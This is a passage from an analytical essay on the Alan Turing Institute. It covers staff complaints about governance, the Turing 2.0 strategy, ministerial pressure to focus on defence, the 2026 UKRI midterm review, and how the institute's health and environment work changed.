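Gurr and Innes wrote to staff that recent months had been challenging and that they were committed to honesty, integrity and transparency. They said they had not seen the complaint, and they did not respond directly to the allegations about culture. The complainants called the reply "performative".

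The institute also pointed to an independent investigation that had found no concerns, but that investigation was about an earlier complaint, sent to UKRI in 2024. UKRI told Civil Society that it had not investigated the complaint itself, because the institute was a separate legal body, and had passed it to the institute's whistleblowing team (*Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). Under its procedures, the institute may bring in outside investigators, but the audit committee and members of the executive team then discuss the results. This is a poor way to handle a complaint about the executives, though it is reasonable for one about, say, a laboratory manager.

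By late October Gurr was making a broader claim, telling the BBC that a third party had independently investigated every one of the concerns and found "no substance" in them (*Turing AI Institute boss denies accusations of 'toxic internal culture'*). He did not name the third party, so outsiders could not judge how independent it was or whether the complainants had been able to give evidence. The complainants, who still worked at the institute, were not persuaded and said its reputation was "in tatters".

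The Charity Commission first assessed the complaint and then opened a regulatory compliance case, as Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025) reported in early September. In 2026 the commission gave the institute advice, a milder step than an official warning or a statutory inquiry.

### Was it the strategy they objected to?

UnHerd (2025) published a less sympathetic explanation, that the complaint came from staff aggrieved that the institute had cut their projects and put their jobs at risk. That may well be true of some complainants, but they could still be right about how the trustees behaved, and because they are anonymous, no one can check their motives. Losing a project also doesn't explain the March 2024 letter, whose signatories asked about recruitment a year before the results of the project review came out.

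In the two letters and the complaint, as the press reported them, staff objected to the appointments, the cuts, the spending and how the board supervised the executives, but very little to the choice of health, the environment and defence as the institute's subjects. Someone could share all these objections and still think Turing 2.0 was a good strategy. The complainants also accused the trustees of failing to give strategic direction, which is closer to asking for a clearer strategy than for a return to the old one.

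The clearest objection to narrowing the research came from an employee who had consulted colleagues and spoke to Times Higher Education in September 2025. The employee opposed the proposal to make defence the institute's main business, calling a single focus "too narrow". The employee argued that AI is valuable because it applies to so many national priorities, and that a national institute should work on that scale. This argument would also apply to some extent to a focus on three subjects. Innes, however, had concluded from the institute's first ten years that it could deliver value only by concentrating on a few projects.

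## Three challenges or one defence mission: funders, ministers and critics

Innes's conclusion that the institute had to focus did not settle what it should focus on. Politicians, academics and think tanks outside the institute had different ideas of what a national AI institute is for, and Turing 2.0 did not fit any of them very well.

### What outsiders wanted

The harshest critics wanted more than a new strategy. In July 2025 the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, called for the institute to be rebuilt from the ground up. Others wanted to wind it down, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026). Compared with those proposals, Turing 2.0 was a modest reform. The founders had given up their vetoes and most of the old projects were ending, but the institute kept its chair, its chief scientist and its main partners. There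 was a case for keeping them, since a new body would have had to win the trust of GCHQ or the Met Office from scratch. But it also meant that some of the people deciding which projects to drop had been in charge when the institute took them on.

Other critics thought a national institute should be good at building AI, and said this one had missed the rise of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The criticism is partly fair, because Turing 2.0 focused on applying AI to chosen subjects and gave fundamental research a supporting role. The institute could reply that it had not ignored the technology, since its 2022–23 report named foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, as infrastructure it would develop for the three challenges (Alan Turing Institute, 2023).

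The Alan Turing Institute had a better answer two years later. In spring 2025 the government commissioned a six-week project to find out how small a language model could be and still reason well about a complicated real task. The researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns, to answer health queries from a person's symptoms and medical history. GPT-4, by one estimate, has 600 times as many. They used budget forcing, which controls how long the model reasons, to keep it from stopping too early or drifting into irrelevant detail. The Institute reported that the model ran on a laptop and performed about as well on this task as the best large models of the time.

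Such a model would be useful to a hospital that cannot send patient data to an outside company. But the result concerns one narrow task, and the team seems to have started from open-weight models, which their developers publish for others to adapt. It shows that the institute could use language models cleverly, whereas the critics had asked why it was not building them. Money partly explains this, since an institute that spends under £60 million a year in total was never going to match the American companies. It could still have made language models a main subject of research in 2023.

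In October 2026 it moved towards doing so. The Alan Turing Institute's *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling* described a post leading the development of models, from data preparation through "medium-scale pre-training" to versions small enough for limited hardware. The institute argued that if Britain relied on other people's models, it could lose control over its security and the ability to inspect advanced systems. With this argument, the institute came close to conceding its critics' point, nearly four years after ChatGPT came out.

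Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs Parliament's cross-party group on AI, instead wanted a "powerhouse" that would give government dispassionate advice on the ethics and regulation of AI. He had raised the project cuts in the House of Lords in May 2025, two months before ministers intervened. Parallel Parliament's *Science and Innovation* (2025) records that Lord Vallance, the science minister, began his answer by citing the £20.4 billion the government was putting into research.

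Turing 2.0 does badly by Clement-Jones's standard, even though the strategy promised to inform policymakers "on the issues that matter most" (Alan Turing Institute, 2023). The institute was also giving up something it did well. *Public policy impacts*, the institute's own list of its successes, includes a method its researchers developed for assessing the risks AI systems pose to human rights. The Council of Europe adopted the method in late 2024, and within a year the institute was planning to pause its research on AI and human rights.

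### Kyle's letter and the board's reply

In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to the board that defence and national security projects "should form a core" of the institute's activities, and that it should strengthen its relationships with the defence and intelligence agencies accordingly. UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute appoints RAF officer amid defence rebrand* (2025) quoted the passage. Computer Weekly reported that Kyle also wanted a coherent programme to serve the government's ambitions in defence, security and sovereign capability, and research that companies or individual universities could not or would not do.

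That last request is the test of additionality, which the institute had left out when it chose its three challenges. Kyle's question was therefore a good one, although he answered it himself.

The phrase "a core" allows for other work. In a September answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Vallance described the letter more strongly, as proposing that the institute "shift its focus to national security, defence and sovereign capability". He also said the institute had to move further away from a broad portfolio, though most of its projects were by then ending or moving elsewhere.

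BusinessCloud reported that Kyle had warned the institute it could lose its £100 million of public funding unless it focused more on defence, whereas Times Higher Education's *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure* (2025) attributed the claim of a threat to employees. The difference probably mattered little to the trustees, since the letter came from the minister whose department funds UKRI, and UKRI's award had almost four years to run.

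Innes and Gurr replied on 15 August. They agreed to "step up" the work on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities, and build closer relationships with those communities at executive and board level. They also promised to do work that industry or individual universities could not or would not do, using almost the same words that Computer Weekly attributed to Kyle. But they did not accept defence as the sole focus, and they said high-impact work on the environment and health would continue where it could support the government's missions and the interests of charitable and private funders.

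This kept all three challenges, but on unequal terms. Defence now had a guaranteed place, while health and the environment had to please both ministers and outside funders. The leaders do not seem to have had a settled view of how that would work. Times Higher Education understood that at a staff meeting in September they first said health and environment work might continue on non-government money, and later said the institute needed to focus on the government's priorities.

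### A resignation and a new programme

Innes had resigned by then. The institute's accounts date her resignation to 27 August, twelve days after the reply to Kyle, and she announced it on 4 September. She said the new strategy and reorganisation were nearly complete and it was "the right time for new leadership". She did not mention the letter or the staff complaints, though most of the coverage did. One employee told Times Higher Education that her departure would not be enough, because some board members and executives had been in post for many years before she arrived.

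Kyle moved to the business department in the same month and Liz Kendall replaced him, so the minister who made the demand and the chief executive who answered it were both leaving their posts within weeks. The demand remained in place, and the technology department said it would keep working to ensure that the institute delivered value for taxpayers.

The programme the institute launched at the end of October closely followed the August reply. Holyrood's *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme* quoted Gurr on "a clear step up" in defence and on tackling "pressing challenges in environment and health". At about the same time, the institute announced the appointment of a Royal Air Force officer. The programme kept the three old areas, and only one of its five missions was in defence, though Horton called it a major strategic shift.

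Much of the institute's growth in defence came outside the missions. For example, it was a founding member of the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership of government, companies and universities that studies security threats involving AI.

### The case for one mission

Ministers never set out their argument for a single mission in full, but it seems to rest on these claims:

1. The institute depends on public money.
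2. A government that pays for an institute may set its priorities.
3. Defence is where a national institute adds most.

Charity Commission figures show that the institute received about three-quarters of its £49.0 million income from government in the year to March 2025, with £24.2 million in grants and £12.9 million in contracts. Grants had fallen from 68% of income in 2021–22 to 49%, while income from contracts had more than quadrupled since 2020–21. A contract pays for a particular piece of work, so a ministry that wants more defence research can pay the institute for it without changing the rest of the portfolio.

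It is harder to settle whether funding the institute entitles the government to choose what it studies. The technology department told Times Higher Education that the institute was independent but relied so heavily on public funding that it was fair for ministers to have "some kind of input", which few people would dispute. The trustees of an English charity must pursue its own purposes and cannot simply take a minister's instructions, but they may accept conditional funding that serves those purposes. Research on defending power stations from cyber-attack plainly can serve them. The trustees therefore have a right to refuse, but they could hardly use it with three-quarters of the charity's income at stake.

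A better objection is that the government had already set the priorities. In April 2024 UKRI tied its £100 million to all three challenges and quoted Innes as saying that five years of funding gave the institute "a foundation for longer term planning". Kyle wrote 15 months later, after a change of government, and new governments are entitled to new priorities. But five-year funding is of limited use to an institute if its purpose can change in the second year, and a mission in weather forecasting or heart disease takes longer than that to succeed or fail.

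Clement-Jones made a different complaint about the government's motives. He said that a focus on defence was not "inherently problematic", but that it was wrong to use one as "cover for broader institutional failure". He had a point, because narrowing a poorly managed institute's focus would probably not improve its management.

There is a good case that the institute adds most in defence. Much of the data is secret, the people who handle it need security clearance, and the agencies have to trust whoever they work with. Most university departments cannot meet these requirements, and a government may not want to depend on a company to meet them. The institute had spent ten years building relationships with the agencies.

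But the same reasoning applies to some of the institute's other work. Patient records are sensitive too, and the heart researchers were building secure systems to hold them and working out how regulators could approve the results. The FastNet weather model was meant to be the first major use of AI by a national weather service. Defence also has its own large research organisations in Dstl and GCHQ, and the institute would have to show what it adds to them. It is fair to conclude that the institute adds a lot in defence, but nobody appears to have published a comparison showing that it adds more there than elsewhere.

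Harin Sellahewa, a professor of computing at the University of Buckingham, told Times Higher Education that a narrow focus on defence could exclude many academics, to the point that people no longer saw the Turing as the national institute for AI. Security rules make this more likely. When the institute advertised for a chief scientific officer in July 2026, it required candidates to be eligible for Developed Vetting, a high level of British security clearance, which would rule out many of the world's leading AI researchers.

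Staff have objected that AI is too widely useful for a single focus. Britain does need AI research in many subjects, but that does not mean one small institute should do it, because the research councils can pay universities directly.

Some funders, such as Roche and Lloyd's Register Foundation, had commitments to health and the environment. Their money was a reason not to drop those subjects overnight, but it could not replace government funding. The institute's total income from outside government was about £12 million in 2024–25, roughly a fifth of its spending, and some of that was unrelated to either subject. Private funders could probably have sustained particular projects, but not two whole challenges.

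Together, these arguments justify giving defence a larger share, but they do not justify the single mission that the next review recommended.

### The midterm review

UKRI published the conclusions of its midterm review over the Easter weekend of 2026. The reviewers found strong foundations and clear scientific excellence, but judged that overall strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". According to UKRI, they recommended:

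- a clear, single-purpose mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core
- stronger and more transparent governance and ways of setting priorities
- bringing back external scientific advice and scrutiny
- closer engagement with the main stakeholders, including seats on the board
- a framework for value for money, agreed with EPSRC

Only two years earlier, EPSRC had published the five-year review, whose panel thought the three challenges were right for the next five years. UKRI gives no reason in its summary why three had become too many. A change in the standard is a likelier explanation than poor delivery, which may have disappointed the reviewers but would be a reason to manage the challenges better. If "alignment" means alignment with what the government now wanted, an institute that kept its health and environment challenges was bound to score badly after Kyle's letter,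 however good the work was.

The findings on management are easier to accept because they don't depend on anyone's view of defence. The word "reinstated" implies that scientific advice had lapsed, so the institute had apparently closed or transferred dozens of projects, or was about to, without a standing group of outside scientists to question its choices. The call for a value-for-money framework suggests that EPSRC and the institute had no agreed way to judge what a £100 million award was buying two years after it began, and EPSRC shares the blame for that.

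The recommended mission is also broader than the one in Kyle's letter. It puts resilience first, which can include a country's weather forecasts, power supply and hospitals. That gave the institute a good deal of freedom to decide what to keep.

A new chief executive, George Williamson, would have to make these decisions. Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory'* reported that he was due to start in May 2026 and that Gurr was leaving for the Competition and Markets Authority. UKRI said that it would help Williamson produce a plan by September, with "critical success factors" to measure it by, and that an independent assessment would follow.

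On 30 November Times Higher Education reported that reviewers had found "positive progress" on value for money and thought the institute was on the right trajectory. This was probably the promised assessment of the September plan, because it came at about the right time and its verdict is hard to reconcile with the one in April. But Times Higher Education called it "a midterm review", the usual name for the April exercise, and UKRI does not appear to have published a statement confirming which review it was. Even if it was the new assessment, "progress" on value for money does not mean that value for money is satisfactory, or show whether the reviewers were content with the new mission.

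### What became of the three challenges

By November 2026 the institute had a single mission, "to secure the UK's resilience for the age of AI", which it used in its job advertisements (Alan Turing Institute, 2026). It had also begun to refer to "Transformative Resilience Goals", which its research themes had to fit. These goals appear to replace the grand challenges, although in July the institute was still recruiting for the "Defence and National Security Grand Challenge". That month it was also seeking a chief scientific officer, who would convene a scientific advisory board, as the midterm review had recommended.

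The institute's defence work grew to include a research centre, AI for Data-Driven Advantage, which studies how the armed forces can put AI into practice. In November the institute was also expanding its research on AI for space, where satellite networks are attractive targets because they can help in several parts of a war at once.

The Alan Turing Institute kept its work on **environment and sustainability** but changed the justification. In spring 2026 it divided its environmental forecasting into weather forecasting "for national security", sea-ice forecasting "for Arctic resilience", and climate prediction for global development and adaptation. The science behind the first two is much the same as before. IceNet can forecast sea ice for a conservation group or the navy, although the choice of customer will presumably affect which regions and seasons the researchers work on. The climate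 theme has little to do with British security, so not all the environmental work had become defence work. Sustainability, the other environmental mission, was still on the institute's list of research areas in the autumn.

Health is missing from that list. In spring 2026 the institute's website still listed health alongside defence and the environment. By October the institute described its mission areas as environment, sustainability, defence and national security, and fundamental research. A longer description of the portfolio that month added "strategic capabilities" but not health.

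Job advertisements are weak evidence that a research programme has ended, and the institute does not appear to have announced that this one has. It may have closed the work on virtual hearts, passed it to a university or placed it under strategic capabilities. The heart team also belonged to CVD-Net, a project that links the virtual hearts of similar patients so that simulations of one can improve the others. It started with people who have a dangerous form of high blood pressure in the lungs. CVD-Net could continue with its other partners. But health was no longer one of the institute's declared priorities by October 2026, two and a half years into an award that UKRI had made partly to fund its health work.
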